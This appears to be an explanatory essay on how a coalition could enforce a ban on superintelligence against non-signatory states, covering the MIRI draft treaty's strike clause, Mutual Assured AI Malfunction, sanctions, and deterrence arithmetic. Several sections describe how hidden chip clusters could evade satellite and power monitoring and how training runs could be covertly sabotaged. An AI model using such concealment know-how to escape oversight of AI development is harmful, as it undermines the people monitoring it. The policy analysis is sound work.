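# Enforcing a ban on AI development against a state that has not signed it: sanctions, sabotage and threats to destroy datacenters

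## What a ban would forbid, and why a state outside it matters

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, nobody has built it. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want an international ban on developing it. Anyone drafting such a ban has to decide how its members should respond to a country that refuses to join. Some proposals stop at trade restrictions and sanctions. Others, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, would let members sabotage or attack datacenters used for the banned work.

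No ban of this kind exists, so the nearest evidence on enforcing one comes from governments that tried to stop other governments' weapons programmes, mostly nuclear ones, and from recent strikes on commercial datacenters. Below, "the coalition" means the states that have joined a ban and try to enforce it, and a "non-signatory" is a state that has not joined or has withdrawn.

### The case for a ban, and the quarrel over it

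Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, argue that companies are on course to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) while barely understanding how their systems work and having no reliable way to steer them. They think the default outcome is that humans lose control of AI and probably go extinct. They would prefer a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can resume safely.

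Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar case in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He writes that even if a brilliant scientist found a way to control ASI, nothing would stop some other company or country from rushing ahead with a version that kills everyone. On the advocates' view, a country that ignores an ASI ban may therefore bring catastrophe on all the states that kept to it, whereas a country that ignores a fishing quota takes only some of the fish. Members would also have a strong reason to leave the ban if they saw an outsider gaining a military lead.

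A ban on "superintelligence" would be hard to police, because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do once trained. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US law proposed by Sanders and Casar, still defines superintelligence by its abilities. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks (a lower bar than the definition above), or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition may suit a domestic agency with inspectors inside the companies. A coalition can't test a model held by a hostile state, but it may be able to estimate how many chips a building holds. An international ban would therefore probably limit computing power, and its main target abroad would be the prohibited datacenter, meaning a site outside agreed monitoring with enough AI chips to train a model above the limit.

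Many people reject the premise. The heads of Meta and of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Among those who do worry, estimates of the danger vary widely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

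How much force anyone could justify depends on this dispute. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and almost any air raid would do little harm by comparison. At one in a million the figure is 8,000, and risking a war between nuclear powers to avoid it would be absurd. Even the 10% estimate overstates the case for a raid, because the benefit depends on how far the raid lowers the risk. A strike that delays one project by a year, while other states carry on with theirs, may lower it very little. The threatened government may well have stayed out of the ban because it thinks the danger is imaginary, in which case it will probably take the threat as an attempt to keep it poor and weak.

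### What is inside a large AI datacenter

The chips are the valuable part of an AI datacenter. Engineers often measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, an AI processor that went on sale in 2022. Servers typically hold eight chips each and are stacked in racks. A leading training site has tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling roughly double that. The site needs its own substation, with large transformers that can take a year or more to replace, plus batteries and backup generators. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove continuously, because the chips shut down within minutes if the cooling stops.

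The network matters more than in an ordinary datacenter because, during training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results every few seconds or faster, over dense bundles of optical fibre and specialised switches. The people on site are mostly technicians, electricians and guards. The researchers who design the models usually work elsewhere, often in another city, so an attack on the building would leave them and their knowledge untouched.

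The datacenters needed to build ASI are hard to hide. Miotti points out in Persuasion that they use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025 with freely available satellite images. The supply chain is also narrow, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Miotti expects this to change, as better algorithms and more efficient chips may, within a few years, shrink the equipment needed to build ASI until nobody can monitor it.

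### Training, running and copying a model

A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets those numbers: the chips run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at each step, for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An H100 can manage about 10^15 of these per second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days perform

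4 × 10^14 × 100,000 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Running the finished model takes far less. The weights stay fixed, and the chips only calculate an answer to each request. Take a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, which makes two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips can hold the whole thing, against the 100,000 that trained it. (Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, takes large datacenters again.)

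Two terabytes also fit on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them over a 10-gigabit line takes about 27 minutes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A government that wants to protect its own model from bombs would instead want to spread copies, and it can easily store them in as many places as it likes.

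Unlike model weights, chips cannot be copied, so an owner who loses 100,000 of them must buy or make 100,000 more. A strike on a datacenter therefore achieves most before training begins and least once the finished weights have been copied elsewhere. During training, the effect depends on backups. Engineers save the weights at regular intervals because hardware fails so often, and an owner with a recent copy stored elsewhere can resume the run if it has other chips.

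### The vocabulary of threats

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop a state from starting something. For example, the coalition could announce that any state that breaks ground on a prohibited datacenter will lose all access to foreign chips. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make a state stop or undo what it has begun, as when the coalition gives a government thirty days to switch off a running datacenter. Compellence is usually harder because the government has to back down publicly, while a deterred government can claim that it never wanted the datacenter.

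A coalition can target the AI project or the state behind it. *Denial* makes the project fail or become impossible, for example by using malware to corrupt a training run until the model is useless. *Punishment* harms the state but leaves the project alone, for example by freezing the central bank's foreign reserves.

*Credibility* is the target's belief that the coalition would carry out its threat if the target disobeys, and only then. People tend to forget the second condition, but it matters because a government that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to switch anything off.

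A *pre-emptive attack* is meant to stop an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent, such as a raid on bombers that are fuelling for a mission that night. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, such as bombing a half-built datacenter because its owner might train a dangerous model there in two years. Most strikes that advocates of a ban have in mind would be preventive, which matters a good deal for whether international law permits them.

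Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival powers would deter each other's bids for AI dominance without a ban, by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think this standoff would be stable only while each side can monitor and attack the other's projects. They rate the risk of war as high under MAIM and low under an agreed halt, based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

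### The means of pressure, from mild to severe

The coalition's mildest option is to offer a state something for joining, perhaps monitored access to chips, a share in the benefits of permitted AI or a promise not to attack it.

Trade measures, which restrict particular goods or markets, come next. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government have signed. The United States already restricts chip exports to China for its own reasons. It tightened those rules in the same month, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new limits cover datacenters in other countries where Chinese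 companies rent computing power.

Sanctions reach further into the economy by freezing assets, cutting off banks and barring officials from travel. If they work at all, they tend to take years, while a training run lasts months. Whether they can work in time therefore depends largely on breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break the limit and its success. Sanctions have time to work against a state that must first learn to make its own chips, but not against one that already has a full datacenter.

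Covert sabotage uses malware, tampered parts or a recruited insider. The attacker can deny it, which lowers the risk of retaliation, but a target that doesn't know who hit it, or why, can't tell how to prevent the next attack. Open strikes with missiles or aircraft remove that doubt, but they kill people and oblige the target's government to respond in public.

Miotti's list in Persuasion runs to export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He writes of "potential intervention" without saying whether it includes force.

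### Where politics stands in late 2026

By early December 2026 no binding international ban on ASI was in force, and none was close. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September US President Donald Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When American officials speak of "superintelligence" or "SI", they therefore generally mean AI of any kind, not ASI specifically.

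Existing limits on AI development are mostly voluntary. On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or penalise anyone. On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't think such steps are enough, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

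The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said would cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne). None of this limits which models either country may train. On the day of the meeting, Trump also told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

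Four days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. The meeting was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed national bans on superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through agreements and export controls, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass Congress.

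If a ban began tomorrow without the United States and China, the non-signatories that mattered most would be two nuclear powers, whereas enforcement is usually pictured as a broad coalition facing one small holdout. Guterres said in Barbados, according to dpa-AFX, that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a few companies. The two countries are presumably the United States and China.

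### Three questions for every case

The threat's credibility depends on whether the coalition is able and willing to carry it out, and on whether the target thinks it would be spared if it complied.

The action's success depends on how long it stops the programme, which is harder to control than whether a building is destroyed. The length of the stoppage depends on how fast the state can rebuild the programme with the chips, staff and copied weights it has left, a process called reconstitution.

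And what would follow? The target might retaliate, move the work underground, or decide that it needs the forbidden technology more than ever.

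## The draft treaty that permits attacks on datacenters outside it

The best-known call to bomb datacenters in defence of an AI ban is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which appeared in TIME magazine in March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and cap the computing power anyone may use in training, with no exception for militaries. He wanted the rule to apply even in countries that had never agreed to it. If intelligence agencies found such a country building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training runs less likely.

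Two draft treaties try to specify who decides on a strike, what evidence they need and when the bombing stops. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call most of their numbers guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the other, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It keeps the same basic limits on computing, and its clause on attacks barely differs from Article XII of the first draft.

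The main change is to the governing body. The book's draft has an executive council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The MIRI agreement starts with a council of two, the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement has to reach everyone because the leaders' head start is short. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country by persuasion, benefits or sanctions, and they reserve force for any that still stay out.

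### Where the limits lie

The agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts, and below 10^22 anyone may train what they like. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because the weights of many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them.

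These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the agreement would allow. They chose a ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computing power.

Outsiders have difficulty counting the FLOP a datacenter performs, so the agreement also limits chips. Members must place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is well above what hobbyists own.

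The two limits fit together, as a little arithmetic shows. At 40% use an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a thousand of them need

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 1,000) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen need about 156 million seconds, which is nearly five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 11.7 days and two years, because they assume a less precise number format that lets the chips run twice as fast, and 50% use. On either set of assumptions, somebody with a legal unmonitored cluster would wait years for an illegal model, while somebody with a thousand hidden chips would have one within a month.

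The table adds the electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and the agreement's own guesses about detection.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Power draw | Chance of finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 MW | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 14 MW | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW | Unclear |
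| 100 | 290 days | 140 kW | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 22 kW | Challenging |

### Could anyone find a thousand chips?

A thousand chips are enough to break the ban quickly and few enough to hide. At 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. They would fill 125 servers in perhaps thirty racks, which would fit in one large room of an existing building.

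The coalition would have to monitor a non-signatory from outside. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on compulsory reporting and physical inspections, but a non-signatory need not report to the coalition or let inspectors in. The agreement also requires members to gather their chips in a few places, partly to make the chips easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A non-signatory has made no such commitment, and if it fears an air raid, it has good reason to spread its chips out.

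Satellites are good at finding sites of more than 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues rate them as somewhat useful but unreliable for finding sites of 1,000 chips, and even that may be generous. A site that small would use about as much electricity as a large hospital, and its cooling units could sit on the roof of a warehouse or factory without looking odd.

Electricity data would help even less. Scher and colleagues don't rely on it for sites this small, and a hostile government is unlikely to hand over its utility records. For larger sites, they suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none hides a datacenter. In a non-signatory state, the coalition could only observe the smelters from above.

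Chip records are more promising. Under the agreement, members would track every new AI chip from the factory, so a hidden site would have to rely on older chips or on a supply chain outside the coalition. But many older chips are already missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China alone, and a thousand H100s would be at most 1% of those. Sales records also show who bought a chip, which may not help much in finding it three years later.

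A secret project could still be exposed through the people who install its servers, fix its cooling and write its training code. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Other governments might notice if a dozen of them moved to the same unlikely country. The agreement offers asylum to informants and their families, and its drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful against sites of any size that the ban covers. An informant may need more than 29 days to reach a foreign government and convince it, though the months spent buying and installing the chips would give some extra time.

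So the coalition would probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but it would need an insider or luck to find one with 1,000. The drafters made all these ratings themselves, and nobody has tested them against a state that was trying hard to hide its sites.

Missing one small site wouldn't be a disaster at first, because a model trained there would use a third of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3. The danger would grow as training required less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three per year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from three to sixty. At a factor of three, 1,000 chips would after five years do the work of 243,000 today. The agreement bans its members from research that reduces the computing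 needed, which should slow the decline, but researchers in a non-signatory could continue.

### Article XII, from evidence to airstrike

If a member learns that a non-signatory has 10,000 chips in one building, Article XII of the MIRI agreement governs how the member may respond.

The member needs "credible evidence" that someone, whether or not they are party to the agreement, is carrying out or imminently intends to carry out activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in breach of its limits. The text doesn't define credible evidence, and no court or panel has to confirm it.

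Proving what a foreign government is aiming at would be very hard, so under the agreement's definitions, members are to assume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. A non-signatory that trained its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 only for uses such as translation and customer service would still count as building superintelligence.

It is less clear whether the treaty permits an attack on idle chips. The shortcut covers training, and a government that has installed chips but not yet switched them on hasn't trained anything. The attacker would have to argue that a banned training run was imminent. This requirement is a problem because a strike does the most good before training starts.

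Before using force, the member should try other measures: trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The rule has a broad exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The 10,000 chips in the example would pass the prohibited level in under three days, far too soon for sanctions to work. A member that spotted the building while its foundations were being laid would have time to try these measures first, but one that found out after the chips arrived would have a decent argument for skipping them.

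The permitted measures include hacking the project, intercepting or seizing chips, destroying the hardware by military force and disabling specific facilities. Attackers should minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives them a lot of discretion. Scher and colleagues considered requiring members to build datacenters away from cities but decided against it, partly because they think an attacker could probably shut down a datacenter without much collateral damage. Such a rule wouldn't have applied to a non-signatory anyway.

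A member can attack without anyone's prior approval. Article XII gives the right to "a State Party", in the singular, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The text requires more agreement for a challenge inspection, in which a team visits a suspected site at short notice, because both the United States and China must consent to it.

This may be deliberate realism, since Scher and colleagues remark that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. The short deadlines in Article XI, on disputes, are meant to make waiting attractive. A member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But Article XI covers only disputes between members, so a non-signatory accused of the same thing has no such chance to clear up a mistake.

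The attacker must then publicly explain the purpose of the attack, identify the targets, state the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. It must do this at the start or "as soon as security permits". This is one of the better ideas in the draft, because the target can see what it must do to be spared. But a state that sabotages covertly, for example by putting malware into a training run, will not want to announce it, and "as soon as security permits" could mean years.

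The attack has to end when the coalition certifies that the banned activity has stopped, when someone verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The attacker may not use the operation to seize territory, change the regime or take resources.

Members also promise not to treat a measured attack under Article XII as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the United States bombed a site in another member state, that state would already have agreed not to retaliate. The promise keeps a raid from dividing the coalition, but it does not bind the non-signatory in the example or any of its allies outside the treaty, so it would not stop them from shooting back.

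Finally, the council reviews what happened. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order extra monitoring of the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or even recommend Protective Actions against it. In the MIRI agreement, however, decisions of this kind need consensus, and the council consists of the United States and China. Either could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft on the book's website has its 15 members decide by majority and report to a conference of all members, which would give the review more bite. (A larger council would also be slower and more likely to leak, which may be why the later draft shrank it.)

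Article XII opens by calling these measures self-defence and describes the attacks as "pre-emptive", though most would be preventive in the sense used here. Whether that wording could make an attack lawful depends on the UN Charter. The notes cite Stuxnet and the pressure on Iraq and Iran as precedents.

### A member that wants to leave

Article XV lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a standard formula in arms control. During those 12 months, the state must send its covered chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, to places the council approves, or destroy them under supervision. After leaving, it can still be attacked under Article XII on the same terms as a country that never joined.

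A state planning to build ASI has little reason to follow this procedure. The agreement lets members keep using AI chips under monitoring, so a large member may already have hundreds of thousands installed and powered. If it expelled the inspectors one evening, 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP by the next morning and reach 10^26 in a month. The quickest breakout might therefore come from a member.

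Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the world scrapped its chips and chip factories, a rogue state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other states ample time to intervene. They left the chips in place to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they are "optimistic" that monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter warning. They also mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out. For example, the United States and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's chips, or members could keep their main clusters in third countries, where other members could confiscate or destroy them.

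If the state that left were the United States or China, Article XII would amount to permission to bomb a nuclear power.

### Would leaders go through with it?

The scheme depends on the target believing that someone will attack. Scher and colleagues argue that once world leaders understand the threat from ASI, they will probably be willing to use limited force against rogue projects. Barnett makes the same argument, reasoning that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through on enforcement. He concedes, though, that leaders might refuse to commit themselves to force, which would leave deterrence too weak. Barnett is also one of the MIRI agreement's four main authors, so his argument is not independent support for the view.

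This argument has some merit. A government that has shut down the most profitable part of its own technology industry has shown that it takes the danger seriously, so its threats will be more credible than those of a government that has only made speeches.

But a leader can sensibly agree to halt AI projects at home and still refuse to bomb datacenters abroad, because bombing a foreign country may start a war. Halting domestic projects costs money, but it may not weaken the country much relative to its rivals if they stop too.

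Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks a particular 1,000-chip project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a raid would halve that chance. The raid would then save 400,000 lives on average. If the target has nuclear weapons, and the raid carries a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people, it would also cause a million deaths on average, and the leader should not order it. If the target has no nuclear weapons and no powerful friends, and the worst plausible outcome is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that kills 100,000, the expected deaths from war fall to 100 and the raid looks easy to justify. The paper's claim is therefore plausible for weak states outside the treaty and doubtful for strong ones.

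The low training limit makes this harder. Setting it well below the level that Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous is prudent, but it means the first violations will probably be harmless. A leader asked to risk a war over a model weaker than one people could download in 2025 will be tempted to ignore the violation, and a cautious violator can then exceed the limit by a little more next time.

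Not every member will fear extinction, either. Scher and colleagues hope to attract governments that support a halt because of unemployment, the misuse of AI or the balance of power. Those are decent reasons to sign, but a government that joined to protect office jobs is unlikely to bomb a datacenter. Members would also have to stay frightened for as long as the halt lasted, which could be decades, and the leaders who signed would have left office long before it ended.

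### The case for doing without force

Katzke and Futerman (2024), by contrast, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an ASI race is so dangerous for the racers that the specter of conflict "may be enforcement enough". They model the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

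Under those payoffs, a state should do what it expects the other side to do, since restraint beats racing by 10 to 2 if the other side holds back, and racing beats restraint by 1 to 0 if it races. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. On these numbers, even quite unreliable monitoring would be good enough, and no state would need to bomb datacenters.

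Katzke and Futerman's payoffs assume that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what ASI could do. They adopt these assumptions, without defending them, to show people who want America to race that their own premises count against racing. The assumptions fit the United States and China reasonably well, but they fit a non-signatory that doesn't believe in the danger much less well. Such a state might assign a payoff of 12, instead of 2, to being the only one with ASI. It would then do better by racing whatever the others do, and reassurance that they are holding back would make racing more attractive.

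They also expect that a state facing a rival's ASI project might attack it with malware, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, with or without a treaty. In their model, this prospect is part of what makes racing unattractive, which puts them closer to MIRI than they first appear. Scher and colleagues agree that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as many treaties do. They put it in writing because they think clear consequences deter better, and because a written rule can specify when force is not allowed.

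MIRI's writers seem to disagree about how far deterrence can go. The notes to Article XII describe deterrence as core to the agreement. But *The Coalition* (2025), a MIRI essay by a member of the same team, describes a plausible future in which deterrence fails because too many powerful people are set on winning. The coalition then has to make building ASI impossible, much as the Allies had to defeat Hitler because they couldn't simply deter him. The essay also imagines that only one of the two great powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, while the other merely has doubts. A council of two that acts by consensus would then need the less convinced member's agreement, though Article XII would let the more convinced one attack alone.

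These views are compatible if the threat is meant for governments that are hesitating and the bombing for those that aren't. Governments that aren't hesitating will go ahead despite even a believable threat, so the coalition has to find their chips and destroy enough of them to matter.

### Abuse and provocation

Letting members attack on their own judgement invites misuse. A member could accuse a rival of secret AI work in order to wreck its chip industry or weaken it in other ways. Scher and colleagues point to the ban on annexation and regime change, the public statement and the review, and they argue that written limits are better than the unwritten practice states would otherwise follow. That argument is fair, but the limits bind the two strongest members least, since each can veto a ruling against itself. Those two are also the members most able to bomb a distant country.

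People have objected on grounds of consent since the TIME article came out. A commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that Yudkowsky was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed, which goes well beyond an enforceable treaty. The usual reply is that an ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. A note in the book's draft treaty compares a non-signatory's creation of even one ASI to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that accepts this comparison will probably have joined already, but one that rejects it will see two great powers claiming the right to destroy everyone else's chips while keeping their own under rules they wrote.

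The MIRI agreement gives outsiders a reason to join. Members may own AI chips, make them and run existing models on them, while the agreement contains a presumption against selling chips to non-members. A small country gains little influence by joining, because it has no vote on the council and the council can amend the agreement without it. The ten elected seats in the book's draft would have given such countries some say.

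An attack on a datacenter could also start a war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical AI catastrophe more than the nuclear war his own advice might cause. Yudkowsky had been open about that trade-off in his article. The MIRI agreement's clause on attacks is more careful. It calls force a last resort, and the notes describe narrowly targeted airstrikes that stop once the threat is gone. These limits may reassure a country that can't hit back, but a nuclear-armed government watching aircraft approach would have to guess whether the raid was really limited to one datacenter, and the attacker may not publish its statement until after the strike.

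## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the dispute over credible threats

The MIRI agreement would have states ban ASI first and then threaten anyone who builds it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would make such threats even without a ban. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They named the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither Cold War superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Critics soon questioned whether anyone would believe the threats, and most of their objections also apply to threats from a treaty coalition.

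### Who would threaten whom

MAIM's main players are the United States and China, each threatening the other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives two reasons for a government to fear a rival's ASI. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may use it to invent weapons that nobody else can counter, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. In either case, the government would want to wreck the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would become the default as governments recognized the possibility.

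The pressure would rise in steps. The attacker would first spy on the rival to find out how far it had got, then covertly sabotage its work, for example by degrading a training run so that the model comes out worse. It would then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Going step by step gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, adds that the attacker has to try the milder steps because it doesn't know whether they will work.

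Delaney gives a grimmer list in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It includes assassinations of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would ruin electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

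Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They would build datacenters far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what went on inside. They would also avoid fortifying the sites too heavily, since a rival might think they were preparing to rush to build ASI.

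Delaney argues that anyone who wants Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity at AI projects, because a rival that can see inside a project and hack it has less reason to bomb it. The drawback is that weak security also helps thieves copy the model's weights.

### A standoff between rivals and a coalition facing an outsider

In a MAIM standoff, both powers can keep building AI while they threaten each other. Coalition members have already stopped, which should make their demand easier to accept. Delaney similarly argues that if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, whereas an offer to slow down together might lead to a deal.

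MAIM also permits more AI development than the MIRI agreement, which would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP, whatever its purpose. MAIM is aimed at bids for dominance, and states may continue any work their rivals can tolerate.

The motives differ too. A Chinese leader who dismisses talk of extinction could still have reason to attack, for fear of an American monopoly on ASI. Members of a coalition threatening a small country with few allies would probably worry more about that country losing control of an ASI than about being conquered by it. They would also have to decide who does the bombing. China knows that nobody else is likely to stop the United States on its behalf, but each of fifty coalition members can hope that another will take the risk.

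In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is what is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. A treaty wouldn't settle this dispute for a country that hadn't signed it.

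### Two conditions for a threat to work

Two bits of arithmetic make the dispute easier to follow. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a non-signatory gains B if its project succeeds and loses C if someone stops it, both compared with never having started. If q is the chance that someone stops it, going ahead is worth (1 − q)B − qC on average. The threat deters a government that weighs costs this way if that sum is negative, which happens when

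q > B/(B + C).

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 20, q must exceed 100/120, or 83%. That is hard to reach, because the coalition has to find the project, decide to attack and succeed. If the chances of these three steps are 90%, 90% and 60%, the overall chance is only 49%.

The coalition can lower the bar by making failure more painful. The table keeps the gain at 100.

| Loss if stopped (C) | What the loss might represent | Chance of being stopped that would deter |
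|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state is no worse off than if it had never tried | 100% |
| 20 | Wasted money and chips | 83% |
| 67 | The same, plus severe sanctions | 60% |
| 100 | The same, plus strikes on other valuable targets | 50% |
| 400 | The fall of the government | 20% |

Rewards also work. If the coalition offers the state something worth 40 for not starting, the project has to be worth more than 40 instead of more than zero, and the bar falls from 83% to 50%. To get the same result without the reward, the coalition would have to add 80 units of punishment.

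The other condition is that the coalition should attack only if the harm it expects to avert exceeds the harm it expects from retaliation. Suppose an ASI disaster would do the coalition 1,000 units of harm, a strike has a 60% chance of working, and the expected harm from retaliation is 50 units. If the coalition puts the chance of disaster at 10%, it attacks, because the strike averts an expected 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 60 units, but at 1% the strike averts only 6 and the coalition does not attack. The break-even probability is about 8%.

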